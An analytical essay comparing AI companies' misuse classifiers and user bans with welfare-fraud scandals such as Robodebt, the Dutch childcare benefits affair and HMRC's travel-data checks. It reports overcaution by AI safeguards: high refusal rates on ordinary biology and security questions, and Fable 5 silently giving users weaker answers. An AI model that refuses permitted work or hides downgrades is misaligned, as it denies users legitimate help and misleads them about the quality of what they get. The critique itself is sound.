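The error rates AI companies publish are far lower than Michigan's 93%, but most can't be compared with it directly. Michigan's figure is a false discovery share, the proportion of accusations that were wrong. Most of the companies' figures measure how often a classifier blocks messages, which is closer to a false positive rate, the proportion of innocent cases that are flagged.

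*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) contains some of the earliest detailed figures. Anthropic's first prototype refused about 44% of traffic on the Claude app, and an improved version refused about 1.74%. The researchers then built a narrower classifier for chemical weapons and tested it on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, where it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is only about 19 conversations, so the estimate is rough.

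The successor that Cunningham and colleagues built would have refused 0.05% of queries. They measured this in December 2025 by running it on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it affect the answers. A probe flagged 5.5% of the traffic and passed it to a second classifier, and the combined score of the two then cleared more than 99% of the flagged traffic.

The new design may account for only a small part of the almost eightfold drop the paper presents, from the earlier 0.38% to 0.05%. The paper's own comparison of systems gives 0.073% for a version of the older design.

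Neither figure separates correct refusals from mistaken ones. But if nearly everyone is innocent, the refusal rate is a useful ceiling on the false positive rate, because mistaken refusals can't outnumber total refusals. A ceiling of 0.05% is impressive, but it still allows up to 5,000 mistaken refusals in every 10 million queries. If errors were random and occurred at that rate, 39% of people who sent 1,000 queries would be wrongly refused at least once.

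Test sets can make a detector look better than it would be in use. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how several models screened 100 biological sequences that stood in for toxins and 100 that stood in for harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5, with no separate classifier involved, refused to engage with 57 of the toxin examples and 37 of the harmless ones. If each refusal counts as a flag, 61% of the flags were correct, but half the sequences in the test stood in for toxins. If only one sequence in 1,000 were a toxin, about 0.15% of the flags would be correct at the same refusal rates.

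Claude Fable 5's rates of fallbacks and refusals depended heavily on who was asking. At most 5% of early sessions involved a fallback, but the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of its tasks, most of them science questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* is a small test that someone ran before Anthropic loosened the biology classifier in August 2026. The tester gave Fable 5 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects, and the safeguards blocked 43 of them. They blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. An older model without the new safeguards answered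 all 120. With only 15 questions per subject, the individual percentages are shaky, but chance can't explain a gap between 15 out of 15 and none out of 45.

Fable 5's safeguards blocked the giraffe question under the broad biology rule that Anthropic had chosen for the launch. The rarity of dangerous users had little to do with it. The rule was wrong about most of the people it affected, and in that respect the launch resembles Robodebt more than a good detector used to find a few dangerous users. The consequences were much milder, because a blocked user received an answer from a weaker model instead of a debt. Anthropic also began correcting the rule within weeks, although the August update still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design.

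A deliberately broad rule also makes it unclear what counts as a false positive. In its August announcement, Anthropic applied the term to very low-risk requests inside the classifier's safety margin. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, defines false positives as uses the classifier is not intended to block. The company had widened the cybersecurity margin for the new model. It said in the summary that the classifiers would keep blocking some benign uses out of caution, and that false positives had fallen since Fable 5's launch. Under the September definition, false positives can fall even if more innocent people are being blocked, because a harmless request that the company meant to block no longer counts as a mistake.

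### Who gets flagged by mistake

Classifiers concentrate their mistakes on particular people, which an average error rate hides. Income averaging similarly hurt casual workers but not people with steady wages. The chemical-weapons classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam-style benchmark, but 26% of those from GPQA, whose questions are written for experts. The researchers attributed this to the classifier's limited grasp of advanced chemistry and found that larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes. In a test of 1,000 chemistry queries from ordinary users, the classifier blocked 3.4% that the model would otherwise have answered, about nine times the increase in refusals it caused on general traffic.

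Biologists have had the same experience with newer models. On the chemistry benchmark *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), Fable 5's refusals were overwhelmingly in the section on biologics (medicines made from living cells or their products), the part of the benchmark closest to biology.

Security researchers report similar trouble, though there is less evidence for it. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US said that terms central to routine defensive work often triggered Fable 5's fallback, including "CVE", the label for entries in a public catalogue of known software flaws. In the exam test, the classifier blocked none of the 15 computer security questions, so it may react more to practical work than to textbook knowledge. Omar, from the earlier example, hopes to pass a background check and become an approved security professional, but Anthropic warns approved professionals that its classifiers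 may still block work they have permission to do.

None of these figures separates users by language. A classifier that has seen little text in a language will probably classify text in it less accurately, which is a plausible reason to worry, but the size of the problem is unknown. One published rule suggests how it could arise. The instructions for Anthropic's 2025 classifier were to flag every conversation in which a user tries to teach the model a new language, whatever the topic, so someone documenting an endangered language could presumably have been flagged.

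This unevenness matters most when a company counts flags before it acts. Suppose it tries to be fair by investigating only users who collect three flags in 1,000 messages. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.01% of an ordinary user's messages, that user has a less than 2 in 10,000 chance of reaching three. A biologist whose harmless messages are flagged 1% of the time has a more than 99% chance, and her record will look to an investigator like a pattern of suspicious behaviour.

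## Who has to prove what?

The outcome for that biologist may depend on whether the company must show that she meant harm or she must show that she didn't. Lawyers call this duty the burden of proof, and whoever has it loses if there isn't enough evidence to decide. It therefore matters most when records are missing or when the dispute is about a person's intention, which often leaves no record.

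The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence has to be. In most civil disputes, the side with the burden of proof wins if its account is more likely true than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Sometimes the law reverses the burden of proof by requiring a court to assume something against the accused until the accused disproves it. The burden can also be reversed only in practice, when the law still requires the enforcer to prove its case but the enforcer acts as though it had done so unless the accused produces evidence to the contrary. Suppose the agency in Dana's country must by law show that she hid income. If it asks her for old payslips and takes her tax refund when she doesn't send them, the law protects her only if she reaches a tribunal.

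### How Robodebt shifted the burden

Robodebt in practice reversed the burden of proof. Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but before Robodebt it treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Its officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if the mismatch remained, required the employer to supply more detailed pay records.

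The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme described how the department gave recipients an income total from the tax office and left them to disprove it. If they didn't, the department averaged the total across fortnights and billed them for any apparent overpayment, with a possible 10% penalty. The legal test still depended on what the person had actually earned in each fortnight.

The expected savings depended on removing the investigators. The government announced the measure in its May 2015 budget, as the main part of a package it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Officials had identified 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. At 20,000 files a year, the old method would have taken 43 years to check them all.

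In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, warned that the plan's use of averaging might be inconsistent with that law. Human Services compared averaged debts with debts staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed, according to a summary of the commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. In February 2015, officials told Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, that the plan would need new legislation. He agreed that they should develop it.

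The next month, officials sent a Cabinet committee a proposal that did not mention averaging. They wrote that no legislation was needed and falsely claimed that the way the department assessed income would stay the same. The committee approved the proposal on 25 March. A law permitting the scheme would have had to retrospectively change the basis on which people had received benefits years before. Commissioner Holmes thought such a law would certainly have met opposition inside and outside Parliament.

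### "You need to tell us"

The department's letters used the words "You need to tell us", as if recipients had a legal duty to reply, although the department wasn't using its legal powers to demand information. It deliberately left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would respond online. It asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some recipients' employers had gone out of business, and other recipients were embarrassed to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

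In the 2015 pilots, about 60% of recipients didn't respond, far more than officials had assumed. The department was writing to former claimants at old addresses or through online accounts they no longer checked.

Replying could be just as costly. Some people logged on and confirmed a correct yearly income total, with no warning that the software would then spread it across the year, including fortnights when they hadn't worked. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had dealt with.

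Silence is poor evidence of guilt. Suppose an agency writes to 1,000 people, of whom 100 owe money, and 60% of each group fail to reply. If it bills everyone who doesn't reply, it sends 600 bills, and 540 of them, or 90%, go to people who owe nothing. That is the same share as in the original 1,000, so the agency has learned nothing about who owes money. Silence is evidence against someone only if guilty people are more likely to be silent, and even then it may be weak evidence. If 90% of the debtors and 57% of the others failed to reply, 85% of the bills would still be wrong.

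Officials defended averaging by saying the department used it only as a last resort, when people had passed up the chance to correct its figures. A Social Services lawyer endorsed this view in 2017, without citing any statute or case. Human Services' chief lawyer later told the department's new head that officials could rely on the best evidence available. The argument has some merit, because an agency can't let people keep money they weren't entitled to simply by ignoring its letters. But the old investigators had dealt with that problem by asking employers. The best available evidence may still be too weak to prove anything, and the department had chosen not to collect evidence that would have been strong enough.

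### The rulings that changed nothing

On 8 March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney ruled that averaging was not enough to establish a debt. *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (The New Daily, 2023) reports that he also rejected the reversed burden of proof, finding that recipients did not have to supply payslips to avoid a debt. Carney ruled against the scheme four more times that year.

Other tribunal members reached similar conclusions. The royal commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal wasn't satisfied that an averaged debt was accurate, and 114 in which it accepted averaging, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. Holmes found that in those 114 cases the tribunal had not considered the legal provisions that might have made averaging unlawful.

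The department could ignore these defeats because the tribunal heard appeals at this level in private and did not publish its decisions. An appeal to the next level would have made the arguments public, but the department never appealed any of Carney's rulings. It corrected the individual cases and kept averaging everyone else's income. To benefit from the correct rule, each person had to understand a debt notice that gave no explanation, challenge it and win.

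Other checks failed too. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked for the legal advice on the scheme. Social Services at first withheld the 2014 warning, then supplied it with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The Ombudsman concluded in a report that April that the system was accurately applying the law, and ministers cited the report for the next two years. In August 2018, an outside law firm sent Social Services draft advice that averaging was not permitted. The department paid the bill but never had the advice finalised.

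The scheme ended only after recipients went to the Federal Court. Madeleine Masterton sued in February 2019, and government lawyers soon advised that averaging couldn't establish her debt. Human Services used other evidence to recalculate the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. Deanna Amato, the student from the previous section, sued in June. In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence of steady income. That opinion took five weeks to reach the responsible minister.

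On 19 November 2019, the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on this basis. It then settled Amato's case and accepted a court declaration that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that she owed anything. By then it had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia. The scheme cost A$565 million more than it saved. At least two young men had died by suicide after receiving debts, and their mothers gave evidence to the royal commission.

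The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government generally not collect a debt while the person is disputing it. It also recommended publishing important tribunal decisions on social security, so that a department could no longer lose hundreds of cases without the public knowing.

### What it took to find officials at fault

The judge who approved the 2021 settlement of a class action over Robodebt saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. Holmes could compel witnesses and received more than 958,000 documents from the government, and two years later she found "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the legal problem hidden.

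In September 2024, an official inquiry concluded that 12 current and former public servants had broken the civil service code of conduct 97 times, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce*. Kathryn Campbell, who ran Human Services when Robodebt began, committed 12 of the breaches, the Commission announced. Her successor, Renée Leon, also broke the code. Neither could be punished because both had left the public service, but for five years they must disclose the finding if asked when they seek government work, according to Austaxpolicy's *Australian Public Service Commissioner releases Robodebt Code of Conduct Inquiry report*. Some of the others were reprimanded, fined or demoted.

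The royal commission had also referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the 2015 Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The agency cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, of corrupt conduct as the law defines it.

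It made those findings on the balance of probabilities, the ordinary civil standard, after taking evidence from more than 40 witnesses. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because a criminal court could not hear their key admissions and the remaining evidence would not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. These are proper protections for people accused of wrongdoing. Most of the people Robodebt billed had received no comparable protections, even though the department needed to meet only the lower standard.

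### When courts presume the computer is right

In England and Wales, a change in the law shifted part of the burden onto people who challenge computer evidence. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the system was working properly, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing the section in 1997, and the repeal took effect in 2000. The Law Society Gazette reported that the Post Office had wanted the repeal. Since the repeal, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't.

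Under this law, prosecutors used evidence from the Horizon accounting system against Post Office branch managers. Formally, the prosecution still had to prove theft or false accounting beyond reasonable doubt. But in many cases a shortfall on Horizon was the main evidence that money was missing, and the presumption meant that prosecutors didn't have to begin by proving the figure was sound. A manager who said the money had never existed needed evidence of a fault, and the records that might contain it belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu, Horizon's supplier.

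The case for the presumption is sensible. Courts deal with till receipts, phone records and speed cameras every day, and the Ministry of Justice has warned that making prosecutors prove that every device worked could slow trials down. The presumption is fairly safe for a simple device whose faults anyone would notice, but much less safe for an accounting system used in thousands of branches, where a bug can produce a shortfall that looks exactly like theft.

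The presumption also gives an institution little reason to look for faults. The first volume of the Post Office inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, concluded that some Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* notes that the volume also describes how the misuse of computer evidence harmed people. The presumption made it easier to convict people when nobody disclosed the errors. It can't be blamed for everything in these prosecutions, since someone who knew about the errors could have disclosed them under any rule.

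Reform has been slow. In January 2025, the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on changing the rule, and an accompanying press release acknowledged that Horizon had exposed the rule's flaws. The presumption was still in force on 10 March 2026, when members of the House of Lords discussed how to change it. One asked the government to pursue the matter through the rules for civil courts as well as criminal ones, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). A minister, Lord Stockwood, has said work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

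### The families who never came home

In August 2025, while the government was considering what to do about the presumption, Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), began using travel records to find parents who had moved abroad but were still claiming child benefit. The Home Office, the interior ministry, identified claimants who appeared to have left the country and not returned. HMRC immediately stopped their payments and asked them by letter to prove they lived in the UK.

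Simon Pilbrow took his family to Vienna for five days in 2023, flying out of and back into Heathrow. HMRC told him it had no record of his return and had stopped his benefit, and gave him a 12-page form to fill in, according to The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*.

HMRC had opened 23,794 of these enquiries by October, when it stopped to fix the problems. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) estimated that 38% of cases involved people confirmed as ineligible. In another 59%, HMRC either confirmed that the parent was eligible or dropped the case after checking payroll records. That is about 14,000 families, close to the 13,700 wrongful suspensions reported in The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

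HMRC knew that the travel data couldn't prove where someone lived. The data recorded passengers' plans, so a cancelled trip could look like a departure. Parents in Northern Ireland could fly out of Belfast, return through Dublin and drive home across the border, so the data would show them leaving but not coming back.

In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff had first looked for evidence that the parent was still working in the UK, and this cleared 12% of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone. For the full rollout, HMRC used temporary staff, decided the check was too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. As a result, it asked parents to prove their case before it looked in its own payroll system, where it had evidence that could have cleared many of them. The Home Office also searched five years of travel instead of one, which is presumably how Pilbrow's 2023 holiday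 came up two years later.

HMRC also asked for a lot of proof. Parents who had travelled to most of Europe received a 14-page letter with more than 70 standard questions, while those who had gone elsewhere received six pages. HMRC had expected the administrative burden to be small and preferred it to asking every claimant to reconfirm their eligibility from time to time. That comparison was reasonable with 6.9 million families receiving the benefit, but it left out what would happen to a family while the money was stopped.

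The share of people an agency finds guilty can depend on how much proof it demands from them. HMRC confirmed 54% of the cases it investigated in the pilot as ineligible, and 38% in the rollout. It attributes the drop to letting parents confirm their eligibility by telephone without further documents. If so, either some ineligible parents passed the telephone check, or the pilot had penalised eligible parents who couldn't produce the paperwork. We can't tell which from the two percentages, so neither is a reliable measure of fraud.

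HMRC began correcting the process within two to four weeks of the problems emerging, whereas Robodebt continued for almost three years after its problems were front-page news. When HMRC restarted the process in March 2026, it restored the payroll check and gave parents a month to respond before it stopped their money. At first it opened no more than 50 cases a week.

### What an AI user has to prove

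When an AI company bans someone, the ban normally takes effect before the user can contest it, and a user who never appeals stays banned. This resembles the welfare cases, except that MiDAS treated a claimant's silence as proof of fraud, while an AI company decides on the evidence it already has, before hearing from the user. We therefore can't judge from the welfare cases how good that evidence is, though they do suggest that many wrongly banned users will never appeal.

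Those who do appeal may have to show that they meant no harm. Omar, the security tester, could send a contract with his client, which would prove that he had a client but not that he wrote the code for that client. A novelist who asked how a poison works would probably have nothing to send. Anthropic's investigators couldn't determine what the toxin researchers intended, even with access to their conversations, so users are unlikely to be able to prove their own intent in an appeal form.

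The user is better off than a Robodebt recipient in one respect, because the company often already has the conversations, while Robodebt recipients had to get five-year-old payslips from former employers. If a flagged question about a virus was part of a long exchange about a school exam, a reviewer can see that without asking the student for anything. A company that bans the student without reading the exchange makes the same mistake as HMRC, which checked its payroll records last.

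Companies also ask for proof in advance. The vetted-access programmes described earlier require applicants to show a legitimate reason to use restricted capabilities. Identity checks only require users to prove who they are. Anthropic was introducing them for "a few use cases" by June 2026, according to the help page versions compared in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks* reported that users may face a check during a routine platform review or as a safety measure. They give a selfie and an identity document to an outside company, Persona, which holds the data. Anthropic can view the records when necessary, for example to decide an appeal.

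Users asked to verify their identity must show a physical, government-issued document, such as a passport or driving licence, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, digital licences, student cards or temporary paper IDs. These checks can help it catch people who open accounts under false names or return after a ban, but a criminal with a valid passport would pass them.

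### Is a ban like a debt?

AI companies can reasonably object that they are not courts. In the Robodebt settlement, the judge called it fundamental that a government have a proper legal basis before telling citizens they owe it money. A company that closes an account isn't claiming a debt, and it can't take anyone's tax refund. Parents who meet the conditions for child benefit have a legal right to it, but nobody has a comparable right to use Claude or ChatGPT. Businesses often turn customers away without proving anything against them.

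Showing a passport is also far easier than reconstructing years of casual earnings. Most people who have one can find it, and Anthropic may allow several attempts if the check fails. A check that applies to everyone who wants a particular capability doesn't accuse anyone. This defence seems right to me for someone who uses a chatbot to plan holidays and could switch to another one that afternoon. A wrongful ban would annoy them, but a full hearing would be a greater burden than the mistake.

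It is weaker for people who need a particular AI system to earn a living. Suppose Omar has built his testing business around Claude and has passed the vetting for its restricted cybersecurity features. If Anthropic bans him, a rival's chatbot may not offer the same capabilities, and he would have to go through another company's vetting with a ban on his record. He could lose clients within days. The ban would be more like losing a professional licence than losing a subscription, and licensing bodies usually have to give reasons and hear the other side. It isn't clear how many users depend this heavily on one company, but the number will presumably grow as more work moves onto these systems.

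The defence also assumes that the company chooses for itself whom to serve. If a government required AI companies to detect and ban dangerous users, a wrongly banned person would lose access because of a public rule. It would then be harder to justify giving them less protection than a benefits claimant just because a private company carried out the ban.

The company can't always wait, even for someone like Omar. The month's notice that HMRC now gives would be absurd if he appeared to be breaking into a hospital's network that night, but much less so if the company only suspected he had opened his account from the wrong country.

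## Can the accused find out what they are accused of?

A month's notice is useful only to people who know what they are accused of. A father told that he is suspected of having stayed in Vienna can look for his boarding pass home, but a mother told only that something is wrong with her claim doesn't know what evidence to look for.

An enforcer can keep an accused person from learning about the decision, the reason for it, or the method used to reach it. If an agency puts her name on a secret list, she may not know that anyone has made a decision about her, so she can't object. If her payments stop and the letter doesn't explain why, she can object but has to guess what to say. If she knows the reason but can't inspect the method, such as the formula that gave her a high risk score, she can answer the charge against her but can't show that the system makes the same mistake about everyone like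 her.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

All three happened in the Netherlands. From 2005, the state paid part of the childcare costs of parents who worked or studied, up to 96% for the poorest families, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Parents paid the rest, known as the personal contribution. The tax authority's benefits department paid the benefit in advance and worked out later what each family was entitled to, so many parents had to pay some of it back.

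The Council of State, which advises on new laws and is also the highest court for disputes about benefits, had recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. According to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of parliament's first inquiry, the cabinet declined, in effect because it wanted the department to process cases mechanically and exceptions would disrupt that.

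In 2013, the media revealed that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to collect Dutch housing and healthcare benefits. Ministers promised tougher checks on all benefits, including childcare. The department received €25 million for extra monitoring and had to recoup that sum every year by cutting incorrect payments.

The Dutch tax authority used a risk classification model to choose some childcare benefit applications for checking. The model was trained on past examples of correct and incorrect applications, and it used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials then examined the high-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International found that these officials couldn't see which facts had produced a score. They therefore couldn't have told a parent why her application had scored high.

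The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Foreigners need lawful residence to qualify for the benefit, but the department could have assessed risk with less intrusive data. Its staff had also used nationality to search for organised fraud, and had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities without needing them. The regulator's report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, recounts that in July 2017 the tax authority denied holding data on second nationalities or selecting people by nationality. The head of the benefits department corrected this in April 2019, the month the regulator's investigators visited the department's offices and examined its systems.

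Other parents came under suspicion because of the childcare agency they used. A team known by its Dutch initials, CAF, looked for people who organised fraud. When it suspected an agency, the benefits department often stopped payments to all the parents who used it. The team's head told colleagues in 2014 that 80% of the people in such groups were "bad" and 20% "good", and the tax authority's director general still accepted the approach. The team's head later testified that he had no particular evidence for these figures and had meant to warn that innocent people would suffer.

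In the case called CAF 11, officials decided on 10 April 2014 to stop payments to around 302 parents. They didn't inspect the agency until late May, and after consulting fraud investigators and prosecutors they concluded there was no evidence of fraud there. The department still demanded several years of benefits back from most of the parents. The National Ombudsman examined 232 of these cases and found that the department hadn't told parents which documents were missing or inaccurate, so they struggled to explain their objections.

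### Why small mistakes led to huge debts

Suppose a year of childcare costs €20,000 and the state pays 90% of it, or €18,000. The parent should pay the other €2,000 but pays only €1,500. If the department recalculated the benefit from the €19,500 actually paid, it would award €17,550 and ask for €450 back. Under its "all or nothing" approach, it instead demanded the whole €18,000 back. A missing signature could have the same result.

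The law did not require this. In 2009, the government's lawyer advised the department to judge each case on its merits and said it could award part of the benefit, although he thought a strict reading of the law was arguable. The department chose the strict reading and asked the courts to confirm it. Poor families had received the largest benefits, so they generally faced the largest debts.

People who owed money could normally ask for a payment plan based on what they could afford. The tax authority refused such plans to anyone it thought had acted with malice or gross negligence, a label it gave to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. A later random check found 94% of these labels unjustified by present-day standards, because officials had no clear evidence, hadn't properly recorded their reasons or hadn't told the parent about them. As with the reversals in Michigan, this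 doesn't prove that 94% of the people were innocent. A memo from February 2016 proposed applying the label automatically to parents who owed more than €3,000, to clear 7,000 requests for payment plans quickly.

Some people didn't know they were suspected. From 2013 to 2020, the Dutch tax authority kept a list of possible fraudsters called FSV. It held 270,000 names, including those of children, and became public only because journalists exposed it, according to DutchNews' *Tax office black list flouted privacy rules for seven years, says watchdog* (2021). An internal investigation found that staff had instructions to treat nationality and appearance as signs of fraud risk (WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022)). The regulator fined the tax authority €3.7 million because, among other violations, the list had no legal basis, contained incorrect and outdated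 information and was poorly secured (EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022)).

### The files and the courts

Parents who went to court received incomplete files. The 2020 inquiry found that officials chose what to disclose, including in court dossiers, to achieve particular legal or political outcomes. In late 2019, some parents who had asked for their own files received many pages of blacked-out text.

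Parliament had trouble getting information too. In March 2017, Palmen, an adviser in the benefits department, wrote in a memo that the department had acted reprehensibly in CAF 11 and should compensate the parents. Her managers didn't follow her advice, and officials left it out of their briefings to the two junior ministers who dealt with the affair that year. Members of parliament received the memo in October 2020 without its most important passages. They got the full text in December, after someone read those passages aloud at a public hearing.

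Parents who won in court didn't necessarily get an explanation either. In March 2017, the Council of State ruled that the department had broken the rules when it stopped one CAF 11 parent's payments. The parent's lawyer, González Pérez, was promised a letter setting out what information was still missing. She testified that the letter she received in May was "just another request for information".

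More often, parents lost, and the Council of State upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of parliament's second inquiry, concluded that the administrative courts had known how devastating the policy was and had failed to protect people from it. It also found that government bodies had made matters worse by sharing unsubstantiated risk scores. The Council apologised in 2021, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*. The cabinet had resigned over the scandal that January, and the state has been compensating families since. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families, though the debts may not have been the cause in every case.

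### How much was the algorithm's fault?

The model explains only part of this scandal, though people often describe it as one about an algorithm. Amnesty International, which wrote the best-known criticism of the model, called it a "small but important" aspect. The CAF 11 investigation began with tips from a municipal health service. Officials decided to stop the payments and chose the all-or-nothing approach, which judges upheld. Parliament had left nationality profiles and blacklists out of the 2020 inquiry's remit, so the inquiry did not investigate the risk profiles, but it could still describe the ruin of thousands of families.

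The model was still a problem. It gave non-citizens higher risk scores because of their nationality, and Amnesty International reports that the department suspended an applicant's payments as soon as the model selected them. But if the department had asked only for the €450, a wrongly selected parent would have faced a delay, some paperwork and perhaps a small bill.

The secrecy also had separate causes. The officials who used the model's scores couldn't see how it had reached them, which was a technical problem. The letters, however, were opaque because of how officials wrote them. An official who rejected a parent's documents knew, or could have found out, which one was missing, and could have told her in a sentence.

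Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) reports that the regulator has questioned whether many of the tax authority's current algorithms comply with privacy law, and that the tax authority considers this exaggerated.

### The system that nobody could check

In February 2020, while the childcare scandal was still unfolding, the District Court of The Hague stopped the use of another Dutch system, SyRI, which combined government records to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Local authorities and agencies chose an area and pooled data about its residents, such as their work, debts, housing and benefits. An outside body replaced the names with codes, ran the data through a risk model, and restored the names of the people the model flagged. Government analysts then decided which of them should get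 a "risk report", which meant they were worth investigating.

The law didn't require the government to tell residents individually that it had analysed their data or filed a risk report about them. The government also kept the model, its indicators and its thresholds secret, arguing that people would otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection.

The judges accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud. The government said SyRI only compared records, while the campaigners who sued feared something closer to a self-learning system, and the court had too little information to tell who was right. SyRI had been used only in poorer neighbourhoods, and the judges saw a risk of discrimination that nobody could rule out. They held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights because it lacked the safeguards needed to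 justify such an intrusion. The government didn't appeal.

The court had no way of knowing whether SyRI had accused the wrong people, and did not find that it had. In effect, it required the government to show that its secret method was acceptable, whereas the childcare parents had to prove that a decision they couldn't understand was wrong.

### When EU law requires an explanation

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. It also entitles people affected by such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two rulings by the EU Court of Justice, both about credit, have clarified these rights.

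SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but wouldn't reveal how it weighted the data, and said that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the lender would have to give the customer an explanation it didn't have, while SCHUFA, which could explain the score, wouldn't have to. Dutch officials who received a risk score without an explanation were in much the same position as the lender.

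The other case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If Dun & Bradstreet considered some of the information a trade secret, it had to show that information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see.

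Neither case involved a ban from an AI system. Omar, whose testing business depends on Claude, could plausibly argue that an automated ban affected him as seriously as a refused phone contract. The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires many online services to give reasons when they restrict users.

Telling people what would have changed the result is also riskier in misuse policing than in lending. If a borrower learns that she would have qualified with less debt, she can pay some off and become a safer customer. But a malware developer can use the same kind of explanation to delete the phrase that got his request blocked, and he remains just as dangerous.

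### Fable 5's hidden downgrades

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the model gave weaker answers to some requests about advanced AI development without telling the user. A researcher using it to help build her own AI could get a less capable model's work and think it was Fable's best. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (2026) that Anthropic had disclosed the practice in a system card, a 319-page safety document.

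The public was told that some requests would be downgraded, but users weren't told when this happened to them. A user whose request was downgraded might conclude that her idea had failed, when in fact she had tested it with a weaker assistant. She also couldn't complain that the safeguard had misjudged her work, because she didn't know it had been applied.

AI researchers objected, and the day after the launch Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would openly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers who connected their own software to the model would receive a reason for each refusal. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The company kept the restriction, citing its ban on using Claude to create competing AI systems and its wish to protect the American lead in AI chips and software. It said most coding and machine-learning work was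 unaffected.

Anthropic changed course in a day, while Dutch parents waited years. Its critics were experts with a public audience, and the company had published the fact they needed, though few people would have found it in 319 pages. Anthropic also had much less to put right. The episode shows that Anthropic could tell users about a downgrade without removing the safeguard. It doesn't show how quickly a company would respond to one banned user who couldn't find out why they were banned.

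### Does secrecy stop offenders?

The government's defence of SyRI is also the most plausible reason for an AI company to say little about its detection methods. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Dangerous users will learn whatever the company discloses.
2. They can use it to avoid detection while continuing the misuse.
3. They couldn't easily learn the same thing another way.
4. The extra harm they do will outweigh the harm that secrecy does to innocent users.

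The first is safe to assume for organised groups. Account resellers have a strong incentive to study how companies catch them, and customers may share what they learn.

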